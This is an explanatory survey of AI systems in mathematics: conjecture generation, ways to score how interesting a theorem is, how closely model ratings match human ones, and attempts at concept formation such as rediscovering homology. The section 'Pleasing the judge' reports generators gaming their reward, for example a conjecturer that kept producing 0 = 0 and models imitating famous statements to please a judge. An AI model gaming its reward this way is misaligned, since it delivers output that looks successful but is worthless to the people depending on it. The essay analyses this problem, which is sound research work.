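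In the second test, MECA wrote 100 new conjectures, and the open-source prover QED had five hours for each, without seeing MECA's partial arguments. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 undecided. Long and colleagues examined those 54 and attributed 44 to technical difficulty and ten to flaws in the conjectures, such as a missing assumption or an ambiguous statement. They count the refutations as successes because a refuted statement was precise enough to decide.

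Running a public prover on the conjectures is a fair test of whether they are well posed, but it shows little about whether anyone should care about them. A conjecture that the prover settles in an afternoon was probably not much of an open problem, and one that it can't settle may just be laborious. The only follow-up the paper reports is the 35 proofs, which came from a program rather than from a mathematician who wanted to know the answer.

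### Agents that follow how theorems build on one another

In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) give an agent one research paper and ask for one new conjecture that an expert would find worth working on. As it reads, the agent draws a graph. Each point is a theorem, split into its setting, assumptions and conclusion. Each arrow connects an earlier theorem to a later one that builds on it, with a note on what changed and what new idea the change needed. The agent finds papers only by following citations backward and forward, and its software prevents it from opening another paper until it has recorded the last one. When the agent notices a promising next step, it writes down a candidate conjecture, which it drops if it finds that somebody has already proved or proposed it.

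One example is about Wythoff Nim, a game with two piles of tokens. A player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The positions in which the player to move loses, such as (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7), follow a formula based on the golden ratio. The starting paper proves that if you arbitrarily declare finitely many positions to be wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow the old pattern again, shifted by a whole number.

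A comparison agent, free to work however it liked, asked whether this also holds for a family of related games. It found that whole-number shifts fail there, and returned to the original game to propose a refinement. The agent with the graph found the same failure but kept following references. It found a 2009 paper, two citations away, in which some special changes to those games produce fractional shifts. It then conjectured a rule for every finite change to every game in the family, with the earlier theorem and the 2009 result as special cases. This is a sensible research move, and many mathematicians would have made it.

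The evaluation starts with a referee agent, which decides whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on the conjecture. The instructions put the burden of proof on the conjecture, so the referee may call it new only if it names the closest earlier results, and plausible only if it records what it checked. A model from a different company checks every serious objection. The referee also gives scores from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and new mechanisms, among other things. For ambition, 1 means a routine exercise and 3 means a major open problem. For new mechanisms, 1 means that existing techniques clearly suffice and 3 means that a proof needs fundamentally new ideas. Both scores rise with difficulty, so a question can earn full marks on them by being out of reach.

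For the main comparison, each of three models was shown both conjectures from each of 30 starting papers, in both orders, and chose which one it would pursue. The table leaves out ties and counts the two orders separately.

| Criterion | Preferred the agent with the graph | Preferred the free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 103 | 54 |
| Insight | 96 | 57 |
| Ambition | 90 | 50 |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 |
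| Clarity | 16 | 19 |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 |

The models preferred the agent with the graph in 50 cases and the free agent in 29, with 11 ties. This difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.02) if all the judgments were independent, but three models judged each pair. When Kambhamettu and colleagues count each starting paper once, p rises to 0.13. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers also compared the conjectures, without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the conjecture from the agent with the graph for eight of them. Choosing at random would give that agent eight or more about one time in five.

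The evidence that the graph helps is suggestive but thin. It is somewhat stronger for the trade-off in the table, where the graph leads to bolder conjectures that are less likely to be true. The study compares AI conjectures only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any are as good as what the mathematician would have asked next. At the time of the paper, nobody had proved any of the conjectures, and Kambhamettu and colleagues say that experts should review them before anyone spends research time on them. They also point out that the method favors extensions of known theorems over unexpected connections between distant fields.

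### Compression as a measure

All these systems rely on some judgment of worth, and several researchers have tried to define one mathematically. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024, cited in other papers as Bengio and Malkin) start from the idea that a good scientific theory summarizes a lot of data in a few words. They propose that in mathematics the data are all provable statements. A good collection of theorems is short, and most provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it improves this summary.

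Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are infinitely many provable statements. As an approximation, Bengio and Whitammer suggest looking at how often other proofs use a theorem. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, turns that into a formula for how much a library saves by stating a theorem once, instead of repeating its proof wherever it is needed:

gain = max(u − 1, 0) × (length of proof) − (length of statement)

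Here u is the number of proofs that use the theorem. Suppose the true statements 48 × 52 = 2496 and (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² each take 40 symbols to prove.

The first statement has 10 symbols. If one other proof uses it, the gain is 0 × 40 − 10 = −10, so the library would be shorter if that proof did the multiplication itself. The second has 16 symbols. If 20 proofs use it, the gain is 19 × 40 − 16 = 744. It also helps prove other facts, such as 48 × 52 = (50 − 2)(50 + 2) = 2500 − 4. The same method works for every product of this form, which is what Bengio and Whitammer mean by being close to many provable statements.

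The formula is reasonable in hindsight but useless for a new statement. Nothing uses a new theorem yet, so u is 0 and the gain is minus the length of the statement. The formula therefore ranks 0 = 0 above the Riemann hypothesis, because 0 = 0 is shorter. A conjecture also has no proof whose length could be measured.

Bengio and Whitammer's second idea can be applied before there is a proof. They suggest that useful theorems are often surprising, and that a system should work on statements whose truth it can't predict. If it thinks a statement has a 50% chance of being true, finding out gives it one bit of information. If it is already 99% sure, it can expect only about 0.08 bits. This is a good reason to skip obvious statements, but some unpredictable statements are not useful either. As far as anyone can tell, the 10³⁰th digit of π is about equally likely to be even or odd, so finding out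 which would give a full bit, but it would teach almost nobody anything. The system would have to consider usefulness as well as surprise, and the usefulness of a new question is again unknown.

### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Gangloff's own measure starts from the theorems mathematicians have already picked out in Lean's mathlib library, not from a theory of what ought to be interesting. Contributors often list a file's main results at the top, which gives 3,205 theorems. Others appear on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, and 1,684 have a description that names them. Gangloff then computes features for about 237,000 theorems, including the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, how many subfields the proof draws on, and how different the statement is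 from earlier ones.

The score of a theorem x is a weighted sum of its features:

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)

Each φ is the theorem's percentile on one feature among theorems in the same subfield, and a statistical fit sets the weights w to best separate the theorems people picked out from the rest. The test of a score is how often it ranks a theorem that people picked out above another from the same subfield. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

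| What the score uses | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| All features available once the proof exists | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| All available features and the model's rating | 81% | 87% | 84% |

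Later use is the weakest feature, and adding it to the others changes almost nothing. This is a problem for the compression idea, at least in the simple form of counting uses. A technical lemma can be used constantly without anyone considering it a highlight. Ratios don't work well alone either, because a routine computation can have a short statement and a very long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

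Gangloff also finds that a single set of weights works nearly as well as separate ones for each group of people, keeping 91% to 99% of each group's signal above chance. Separate weights for each branch of mathematics do no better than shared ones, although Gowers's account of the two cultures might lead one to expect different weights for combinatorics and algebra. The result covers only what these features can express, and mathlib's contributors have much in common. Still, the same weights do almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath, another proof system, at predicting which theorems its users put on their list of 100.

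The method is much less useful for posing questions, though, because its best features describe the proof, which someone choosing a question doesn't have yet. Gangloff tested features of the statement alone on research papers outside formal libraries, using them to guess which results the authors would mention in their introductions. The guesses were right in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A language model given the same statements was right in 67%.

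Gangloff also tested whether the score could choose between close variants of a theorem, as mathematicians constantly have to. For 1,467 human-selected theorems, a language model wrote dull alternatives, such as special cases, weaker versions and pointless generalizations. The score initially seemed good at finding the original, but this was because some features used the preceding text, which people had written to lead up to the theorem. Without those features, it ranked the real theorem first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random choice. Most of this small gain disappeared on kinds of variants not used in the fitting. The score therefore separates highlights from ordinary lemmas, but is barely able to pick out a good formulation over a slightly worse one.

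### How far model ratings agree with human ones

Of the scores in Gangloff's table, only a language model's rating needs neither a proof nor later use, so it is the natural way to judge new questions. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ratings match people's in *A Matter of Interest*. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate contest problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Then they asked 12 language models to rate the problems.

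Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings across problems. When the people were split into two halves, one half's averages accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did.

The models agreed less well with people in other ways. Most models gave too narrow a range of ratings. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on the 100-point scale, while single models were 12.4 to 21.9 points from people. Combining the ratings of four models reduced their distance from people to 9.1 points. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of possible reasons for finding a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers ran from "not important" to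 "very important" on every reason. Most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even when Mishra and colleagues asked 50 times.

The models also rated problems as interesting largely to the extent that they rated them as difficult. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings, while for the reasoning models the figure was 90% or more.

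Finally, three of the models wrote 90 contest problems. The researchers threw out the invalid ones and showed the rest to new participants without saying where they came from. The average interest ratings were 59, 62 and 63, depending on the model, so people found many of the problems engaging. But the models' own ratings predicted the human ratings poorly. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ones, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance.

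This last result matters most for conjecture generators, which need a judge that works on machine-made questions. The study is small, though, with only 18 problems in its first part, two of them controls, and newer models may be better judges. Contest problems also differ from research questions because their answers are already known and they are meant mainly to be fun to solve.

### Pleasing the judge

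If one model's ratings were the reward for training another to write questions, the second model would learn whatever raises the score, including the first model's biases. For example, if the first model rates hard questions as interesting, the second will learn to write hard questions. Similarly, the conjecturer that kept concluding 0 = 0 had found statements that satisfied its training signal but weren't worth proving.

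Gangloff's language model did better than the features at guessing which theorems are on curated lists, apparently because it had learned which results textbooks and surveys treat as landmarks. A generator could score well with such a judge by writing statements that look like famous ones. Wong and colleagues report that language models already tend to do this when simply asked for a new conjecture. The models rephrase famous conjectures, extend existing theories in the obvious way or offer grand-sounding stories with no checkable claims. Kambhamettu and colleagues worry that their own judges may favor conjectures that merely sound ambitious.

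A panel of judges may help, as the combination of four models did in Mishra and colleagues' study. But when Gangloff had two models from different companies rate the same theorems, their rankings were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.9), so the second model added little. Bengio and Whitammer suggest a generator that samples questions in proportion to their score instead of always picking the highest-scoring one. This should keep the questions varied, but it would still favor the kinds of questions the judge scores highly. Variety is a concern because the survey by Ding and colleagues reports a criticism that training AI systems on people's preferences makes their research ideas more alike.

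Kambhamettu and colleagues propose combining several signals in a later version of their system. They argue that rewarding provability alone tends to produce routine consequences of known theorems, while rewarding ambition alone tends to produce implausible claims. It is harder for a worthless question to do well on proof attempts, searches for counterexamples, checks against the literature and expert opinions all at once. It is still possible, because proof attempts and literature searches mainly establish that a question is precise, open and not too easy. The question about the digit of π meets all three conditions, and only the experts would reject it.

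### Checks from outside

The best evidence that a question was worth asking is that other people build on it. Gangloff tried to measure this for theorems by looking for later papers that cite a particular result by its number, as in "Theorem 3.2 of [12]". The comparison used 4,244 papers in which some results had such citations and others did not. Given a cited and an uncited result, an automatic score combining a set of features with a language model picked the cited one in 60% of pairs. Predictions based on whether the authors mentioned a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma were right in 62.5%. The score was almost as good as the authors' choices at predicting which results others would use, but neither was very accurate.

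Citations come too late and too rarely to train a model on directly. Using them only as a final check avoids part of the problem with judges, because a generator can't learn the habits of readers whose reactions it never sees. But citation counts have their own distortions, because mathematicians cite well-known authors more and a company can draw attention to a conjecture by publicizing it. A count would also have to leave out citations from AI-written papers.

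A proof is now weaker evidence that a conjecture was worth posing than it was in 1988. When Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture, she spent time that she could have spent on something else, which is good evidence that she found it worthwhile. QED's 35 proofs of MECA's conjectures took at most five hours of computing, and no one had to be interested in the answers. It would be stronger evidence if a mathematician used, generalized or taught one of those results.

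Fajtlowicz kept a running list of Graffiti's conjectures, called *Written on the Wall*, and graph theorists picked the ones they wanted to work on. Researchers could run a proper test in a similar way, using the 54 conjectures that QED couldn't settle, after fixing the ten with flaws. They would mix these with open questions that people had posed in papers on the same topics, and list them all in the same format without saying where each came from. After a few years, they could count how many of each kind mathematicians had chosen to work on.

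## Whether AI systems can form new concepts and theories

Concept formation is the invention of a definition or framework that makes many results easier to state or prove. Examples include Galois's groups and Alexander Grothendieck's work in the twentieth century. Some questions can't be asked until somebody has made the right definition. For example, nobody could ask whether every group is sofic before mathematicians had defined groups.

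### How a definition can make a problem easier

Take the equation y² = x³ + x + 1, and suppose that the only numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and that only remainders after division by 5 count. Then x = 2, y = 1 is a solution, because 2³ + 2 + 1 = 11, which leaves remainder 1. There are eight solutions like this, and mathematicians add one more "at infinity", which makes nine. The equation also has solutions in larger number systems with 25, 125 and 625 elements. There are 27, 108 and 675 of them, and the first count determines all the others:

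number of solutions with 5ⁿ elements = 5ⁿ + 1 − (αⁿ + βⁿ)

Here α and β are two numbers with product 5 and sum 5 + 1 − 9 = −3.

If x and y can be complex numbers, the solutions form a surface shaped like a doughnut. It has one piece, two independent kinds of loop (around the hole and around the tube), and one enclosed cavity. Correspondingly, the formula has one term equal to 1, two terms for α and β, and one term equal to 5ⁿ. In 1949 André Weil conjectured that the shape of the complex solutions predicts the terms of such formulas for much more general equations. But nine separate points have no loops, so no existing theory of shape applied to them.

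From the late 1950s, Grothendieck and his colleagues developed a wider definition of a space, which let mathematicians count something like loops even for equations in finite number systems. Much of Weil's pattern then followed from a general counting principle, and Pierre Deligne proved the hardest part in 1973. Bernard Dwork had already proved one of Weil's conjectures without this theory in 1960. But Deligne's work also settled the Ramanujan conjecture, and Andrew Wiles used Grothendieck's theory in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

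In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) study concept formation separately from proving. To explain why, they quote Grothendieck's remark that naming and describing things "always precedes the proofs and gives us the means to prove".

A new framework is harder to judge than a proof. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) points out that there are no rules about which objects a mathematician may invent, and no point at which a framework is finally correct. A good framework keeps appearing in other branches of mathematics, and other people start using it. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company AxiomMath, said in the same article that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

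*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI systems had completely formalized Wiles's proof by October. This requires a correct formal version of every concept the proof uses, including some very abstract ones. The systems can therefore work with a large theory, but people had already formed its concepts.

### Homology

The loops in Weil's pattern belong to homology, a way of measuring the holes in a shape. Homology grew out of a puzzle about polyhedra. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, V − E + F, always seemed to be 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame, which has a hole through the middle, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians took more than a century to work out what the exceptions had in common.

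Suppose you cut a surface into triangles and draw a loop along the edges. On a sphere, every loop is the border of some patch of triangles, but on a doughnut, a loop around the hole or around the tube is not. Every other loop on the doughnut can be made by combining these two with borders of patches. The number of independent loops that are not borders is b₁, which is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a doughnut. The Betti numbers are b₁ and the similar numbers for pieces (b₀) and enclosed cavities (b₂).

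One can calculate them from two tables of numbers. The first records which two points each edge joins, and the second records which three edges surround each triangle. The rank of a table is the number of columns left after removing every column that is a combination of the others. If the ranks are r₁ and r₂, then

b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂

The smallest ways to make a sphere and a doughnut out of triangles give these values:

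| | Sphere (tetrahedron) | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| Points, edges, triangles | 4, 6, 4 | 7, 21, 14 |
| Ranks r₁ and r₂ | 3 and 3 | 6 and 13 |
| b₀, b₁, b₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| V − E + F | 2 | 0 |

The ranks cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which leaves V − E + F. This explains Euler's observation and its exceptions, because the total depends on the surface's holes and not on how the surface is divided. Henri Poincaré established this in the 1890s.

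### The experiment that rediscovered it

Aggarwal and colleagues built a system to test whether it would find the relation between V − E + F and the Betti numbers without being told about either. They gave it 50 to 200 surfaces of each kind, describing each by the sizes and ranks of the two tables. They also supplied each table's nullity, which is its number of columns minus its rank. The system could combine these quantities using arithmetic and the logical operations "and", "not" and "implies".

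Two agents play against each other. The conjecturing agent controls a program that searches for formulas that fit the data, first producing short formulas and then joining them into a statement such as "if this holds, then that holds". The skeptical agent decides how much weight each surface gets, so it can leave out doughnut-shaped surfaces at first and add them later as counterexamples. Software translates each statement into Lean, where an automatic prover tries to prove it. The round ends when a statement is proved or after 50 statements. A proof earns the conjecturing agent its largest reward, and the skeptical agent loses the same amount. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements, but no reward for finding interesting ones.

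The main test used spheres and doughnuts. To measure what each part contributes, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the system again with parts removed:

| Version | Statements made | Used b₁ | Used V − E + F | Share of proven statements that used either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 410 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provable statements | 750 | 3.2% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| No skeptical agent | 389 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
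| Formula search alone | 750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the complete system made a statement that connected the two ideas. One version of the statement was that, for the surfaces in the data, if b₁ is 0, then V − E + F is not 0. On a harder collection that included surfaces in several pieces, the system found that if V − E + F equals b₂, then b₀ equals b₁.

The reward for proofs had a clear effect on b₁ but almost none on V − E + F. This matches the history, since Euler noticed V − E + F by counting, while mathematicians arrived at Betti numbers by trying to prove why it varies. The skeptical agent's effect on b₁ is less certain because the uncertainty ranges for 4.6% and 5.7% overlap.

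The experiment is much less like Poincaré's achievement than the word "rediscovered" suggests. Historically, the hardest step was seeing that tables of points, edges and triangles, analysed with linear algebra, contain information about shape. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely control for this step. In their data, b₁ is the nullity of one table minus the rank of the other, so the system only had to find the right subtraction. In the main test, spheres and doughnuts also differ only in b₁ and size, which makes b₁ easy to notice.

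The researchers also knew what to look for, and found the statements containing b₁, about 23 of the 410, by searching for the known formula. The system did not single out b₁, name it or use it to build further definitions. Its other statements included E = E and b₁ = b₂ − 1, which is true of spheres but false of doughnuts. If homology had been unknown, someone would have had to notice that a few of the statements were more valuable than the rest.

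The mathematician Michael Harris had proposed a stricter version of the task in an essay. He suggested giving a geometry program only Euclid's axioms, letting it make its own constructions for as long as it takes, and seeing whether it finds Euler's number. Aggarwal and colleagues think they have essentially met this challenge. But choosing the surfaces and the quantities was a large part of the work Harris wanted the program to do.

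### Language models on the same data

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the spheres and doughnuts to five language models as rows of eight unlabeled numbers and asked for an interesting formula. They gave each model six prompts with varying hints, ten times each. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized homology in 12 of its 60 answers, and the other four models never did. When a seventh prompt hinted at "invariants of shape", Fable 5.2 succeeded in all ten attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in one. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes interpreted the rows as a pattern of neighboring fractions from number theory.

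These models were all trained on textbooks on homology, so the test measures whether they recognize a concept, not whether they can form one. The researchers themselves judged which answers passed, and no human mathematicians tried the task for comparison. Fable 5.2's successes are also hard to interpret. Aggarwal and colleagues report that models trained after the first release of their paper could mostly describe its contents from memory, so a newer model may have remembered the answer.

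Still, the result is surprising for systems that solve famous problems. A typical answer from Astra described every row with just two numbers, t and s:

(3t, 2t, t + s + 1, 3t, t + s, 2t − 1, 2t − s, 1), where s is 1 or −1

This is correct and contains the concept implicitly. The first three entries are the numbers of edges, triangles and points, so V − E + F = (t + s + 1) − 3t + 2t = s + 1. Astra had isolated Euler's number, shifted by one, but presented it as a choice of sign between "two parallel affine lines". It had found a very short description of the data but had not said what the description was about.

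### Measuring a concept by how much it shortens

Several researchers have proposed judging concepts by how much they compress mathematics, that is, by how much they shorten its descriptions. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give the most developed version of this proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. They represent mathematics as a network whose points are statements and whose connections are steps of reasoning. A step can need several statements at once, as when "A" and "A implies B" together give "B", so the network is a hypergraph, meaning that a connection can join more than two points. A proof is a part of the network that leads from the axioms to a theorem.

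Almost all of this network is worthless. If you start with ten proven statements and, at each stage, join every pair from the previous stage with "and", you have 100 statements after one stage, 10,000 after two, and 10¹⁶ after four, all true and none worth reading. Human mathematics is a tiny part of the network, and Barkeshli and colleagues ask what distinguishes it from the rest.

One candidate is the value of definitions as abbreviations. Suppose the same block of 20 steps appears in ten proofs. Written out each time, it takes 200 steps. If somebody gives the block a name, it costs 20 steps to write once and one step each time a proof uses it, for a total of 30. The measure, which Barkeshli and colleagues take from research on libraries of computer programs, is

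utility = cost of the old proofs − cost of the definition − cost of the rewritten proofs

Here, naming the block saves 200 − 20 − 10 = 170 steps. If it had appeared in only one proof, the result would be 20 − 20 − 1 = −1, so naming it would not be worthwhile. Gangloff used nearly the same calculation for theorems instead of definitions.

The savings grow enormously when definitions build on other definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a study of mathlib in which the longest proof takes about 600 lines. Fully expanded into Lean's most basic terms, it would grow to about 10¹⁰⁴.

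Definitions also change how hard it is to find a proof. Suppose a proof has 40 steps with three plausible moves at each, which makes 3⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A definition that replaces 20 of those steps with one leaves 21 steps. It also adds a fourth possible move at each step, so there are 4²¹ paths, or about 4.4 × 10¹². But if the library also contains five definitions irrelevant to this proof, there are nine moves at each step and 9²¹ paths, nine times as many as without any definitions. Real provers narrow the search by first selecting the definitions that look relevant, but a system that keeps inventing definitions still has to discard most of them.

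### Ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. Current provers meet or nearly meet several of them, such as working in a language that can express new ideas and producing proofs that others can check. The more demanding criteria require the system to propose its own definitions, select a few results as its discoveries, and give reasons for the selection. It should also produce a research program, and independent evidence should support its choices. If it adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, it should keep finding new things indefinitely.

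Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro rated five existing systems on these criteria. Fermat, which works on elementary mathematics such as arithmetic, did best. It can introduce definitions, and it evolves its own measure of which statements are interesting. But its reward comes from reproducing a set of goals that people gave it, so people still decide what it works toward. None of the 15 ratings for "research program" was a full pass. The ratings are rough evidence at best, since the three models gave three different answers on whether AlphaEvolve could keep expanding its knowledge.

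According to Barkeshli and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to reward a system for creating a good definition. The utility formula is an obvious candidate because a program can compute it. It would give provers a checkable reward for concepts, which their training lacks.

### What compression misses

A system that earned this reward might still form poor concepts. Astra's two-number formula compressed eight columns almost perfectly, but a reader could learn nothing about holes from it. Similarly, OTTER, a theorem prover from before the era of language models, found a single equation that defines a group. The usual definition needs several equations, so OTTER's is shorter by one measure, but textbooks still use the usual one because people can see what each of its equations is for.

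A search for repeated blocks of argument also finds only blocks that look the same. By 1831, groups could have shortened arguments that appeared in both Gauss's work on remainders and Galois's work on rearranging roots, but the two used different symbols and vocabulary. Most of the discovery was seeing that the arguments had the same structure. Once somebody has seen this, it is easy to calculate how much groups shorten them.

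Some useful patterns never become definitions. Analysts reuse estimation methods that experts recognize but nobody has managed to package as a lemma. Barkeshli and colleagues mention that the analyst Clifford Taubes finds it difficult to write a paper of under 100 pages, while ten pages are often enough in algebra. A measure based on named building blocks would therefore undervalue much of analysis.

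Barkeshli and colleagues also acknowledge that people value results for reasons unrelated to the network. A theorem may be surprising, or may matter because people failed to prove it for a century. Much mathematics exists because physicists needed it. If nothing in the network itself distinguishes human mathematics from the rest, they write, an AI system would have to understand people before it could find mathematics that people care about.

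### Tests without the answer in the textbooks

It would be more convincing if a system formed a concept that it could not have read about. Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", which uses the Ramanujan conjecture, aims at this. One can state the conjecture with school algebra. Multiply out

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

and look at the numbers in front of the powers of x. They begin 1, −24, 252, −1472, 4830. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that, for a prime p, the number in front of xᵖ is never larger in size than 2p^(11/2). For p = 5 the limit is about 13,975, and the actual number is 4830.

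Deligne proved this by showing that each of these numbers, like the −3 in the formula for counting solutions, is a sum of two numbers α and β. Here the product of α and β is p¹¹ instead of 5. Both α and β come from counting the solutions of another set of equations, so Grothendieck's theory applies. None of this is apparent from the statement, so proving it is a good test of whether a system can create a theory when it needs one.

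*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) traces the test to a January 2025 lecture by Sarnak. There he postulated, in effect, that people will be able to understand why the statements that greatly interest them are true. If not, he said, people would know that such statements are true without understanding why, and "we will have to rethink what mathematics is". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since created this situation, at least temporarily.

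Nobody has reported running the test. Language models are unsuitable for it because their training data includes material about Deligne's proof, and systems that start only from axioms have not gone beyond elementary arithmetic and logic. Researchers would also have to interpret a success, because a system could solve the problem with an elementary proof, without forming a theory.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) asked whether AI could discover structures such as perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced around 2011. Researchers could test this with a model trained only on mathematics from before 2011.

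The choice of date matters. A cut-off of 1830, before Galois's main paper, would leave so little text that the model might fail for lack of general ability. A recent cut-off would leave plenty of text, but that text may already partly contain the idea. The developers would also have to remove later editions, lecture notes and misdated web pages, and the homology study shows how easily a model can absorb an answer. Barkeshli and colleagues propose the experiment in a footnote but do not run it.

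Jiang and colleagues propose testing whether a new definition simplifies tasks that played no part in creating it, which requires no historical model. Suppose a system extracts the 20-step block from ten proofs, and someone then tries it on ten others. Each further use saves 19 steps, so if the block appears in four of them, it saves another 76. If it appears in none, the definition merely fitted the proofs it came from. In the homology experiment, one could check whether b₁ shortens proofs about surfaces with two or three holes, which were not in the data. The test is the easiest of the three to run, since it needs only a formal library and a prover, but it too is so far only a proposal.

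A different standard is the Birch Test, which He (2025), in *Mathematics*, also discusses. A discovery passes if an AI system made it without human guidance, people can interpret it, and it is substantial enough for experts to work on. No discovery had passed by November 2025.

### Whether anybody has adopted an AI's concept

The nearest case to an AI system forming a new concept is from 2022, when Yang-Hui He and three colleagues used machine learning to sort elliptic curves by rank. While trying to understand why it worked so well, they averaged certain numbers over thousands of curves and saw waves that reminded them of flocks of starlings, so they called the patterns murmurations. Number theorists have since adopted the concept and proved that related patterns exist. Machine learning led to the discovery, but people made the plots, saw the waves and named them. Kontorovich compares such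 uses of AI to Gauss using long tables of primes to guess how common they are.

The 2026 results include new constructions, such as the one in the Unique Games proof, and methods that people have reused, such as the one from the unit distance problem. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved an Erdős problem about a generalization of the prime numbers by abandoning the approach from probability theory that people had used for 60 years. Its proof takes less than a page, and the mathematician Jared Lichtman considers it worthy of Erdős's imaginary book of perfect proofs. The proof takes a new viewpoint, but it does not introduce a general concept that people now use for other problems.

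At the end of November, Aggarwal and colleagues wrote that AI systems had not independently produced any concept with the clarity and significance of homology or a group. Almost no human mathematician meets that standard either. A fairer test would be whether AI systems can produce an ordinary useful definition, of the kind that appears in many good papers and that a few dozen specialists adopt. The October manuscripts may already contain such definitions that have not yet been recognized, since specialists have had only two months to read them.

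Some observers instead look at which fields AI has contributed to. In May, Thomas Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory". Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, and finding the right definition is often most of the work. His remark may become outdated as quickly as Daniel Litt's about algebraic geometry and number theory, but an AI proof of an open problem in category theory would still answer a question that someone else had posed. An AI-created definition that category theorists began to use would be much better evidence that AI can form new concepts.

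### Theory as a by-product of solved problems

People who expect AI to build theories can point out that mathematical concepts have usually grown out of problems. Groups came from the study of equations, and Betti numbers from exceptions to Euler's formula. Systems that prove thousands of theorems also produce many thousands of lemmas, and those that recur are natural candidates for a name. On this view, nobody needs to reward a system for forming concepts, because solving harder problems will require them.

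Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that even very fast AI systems will have to rely on definitions, since they will be no more able than people to handle proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Even a much faster search reaches only slightly longer proofs. The homology experiment gives this argument some support on a small scale. The system used b₁ more often when it earned a reward for provable statements, although nobody had told it that b₁ was interesting.

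Evidence also suggests that solving problems does not yet lead to good abbreviations. *Studying proof data with proof theory* found that the intermediate claims in many of OpenAI's formal proofs made those proofs longer. A system that solves each problem separately gets little benefit from preparing a lemma for the next one.

Any useful concepts that AI systems form may be useful only to machines. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that Lean's libraries contain many definitions that people find trivial, and that a superhuman system might regard a two-page explanation of Wiles's proof as adequate. Such a system's concepts might be too large for people to work with. Kasirzadeh distinguishes between progress as a checklist of solved problems and progress as an open-ended activity that depends on human purposes. Concepts that only machines can use would help solve more problems, but on the second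 view they would not count for much until people could use them.

One could look for early signs of theory building in OpenAI's October collection by counting the definitions that first appear in one manuscript and are then used in another on a different problem. This count would be more informative than the citations that some of the papers already make to one another. If theory grows out of solved problems, the count should rise from one large release to the next, and some of those definitions should start to appear in papers by people.

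## Knowledge graphs, tools, memory and shared workspaces

People can adopt a new definition or theorem only if they can find it, connect it to what they know, and trust what it depends on. Three of the five barriers that Jiang and colleagues describe make this harder: provers treat results in isolation, mathematical software doesn't fit together, and AI systems collaborate poorly with people. Developers are trying to remove these barriers with maps of mathematics, theorem search, checkable answers from outside tools, lasting memory and shared workspaces. Most of what they have built so far helps people translate known mathematics into Lean.

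### Maps that link ideas to Lean code

The simplest map in use is the blueprint. People write a proof in ordinary prose, divided into definitions, lemmas and theorems. Each entry lists the entries it depends on and links to its Lean version. Software by Patrick Massot draws these dependencies as a graph, so people can see which lemmas are ready to prove because everything they need is finished.

As a project changes, the blueprint and the Lean code no longer match. LeanArchitect, a tool by Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, therefore extracts the blueprint's data from the code itself. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an AI agent is assigned to update the blueprint whenever the code changes.

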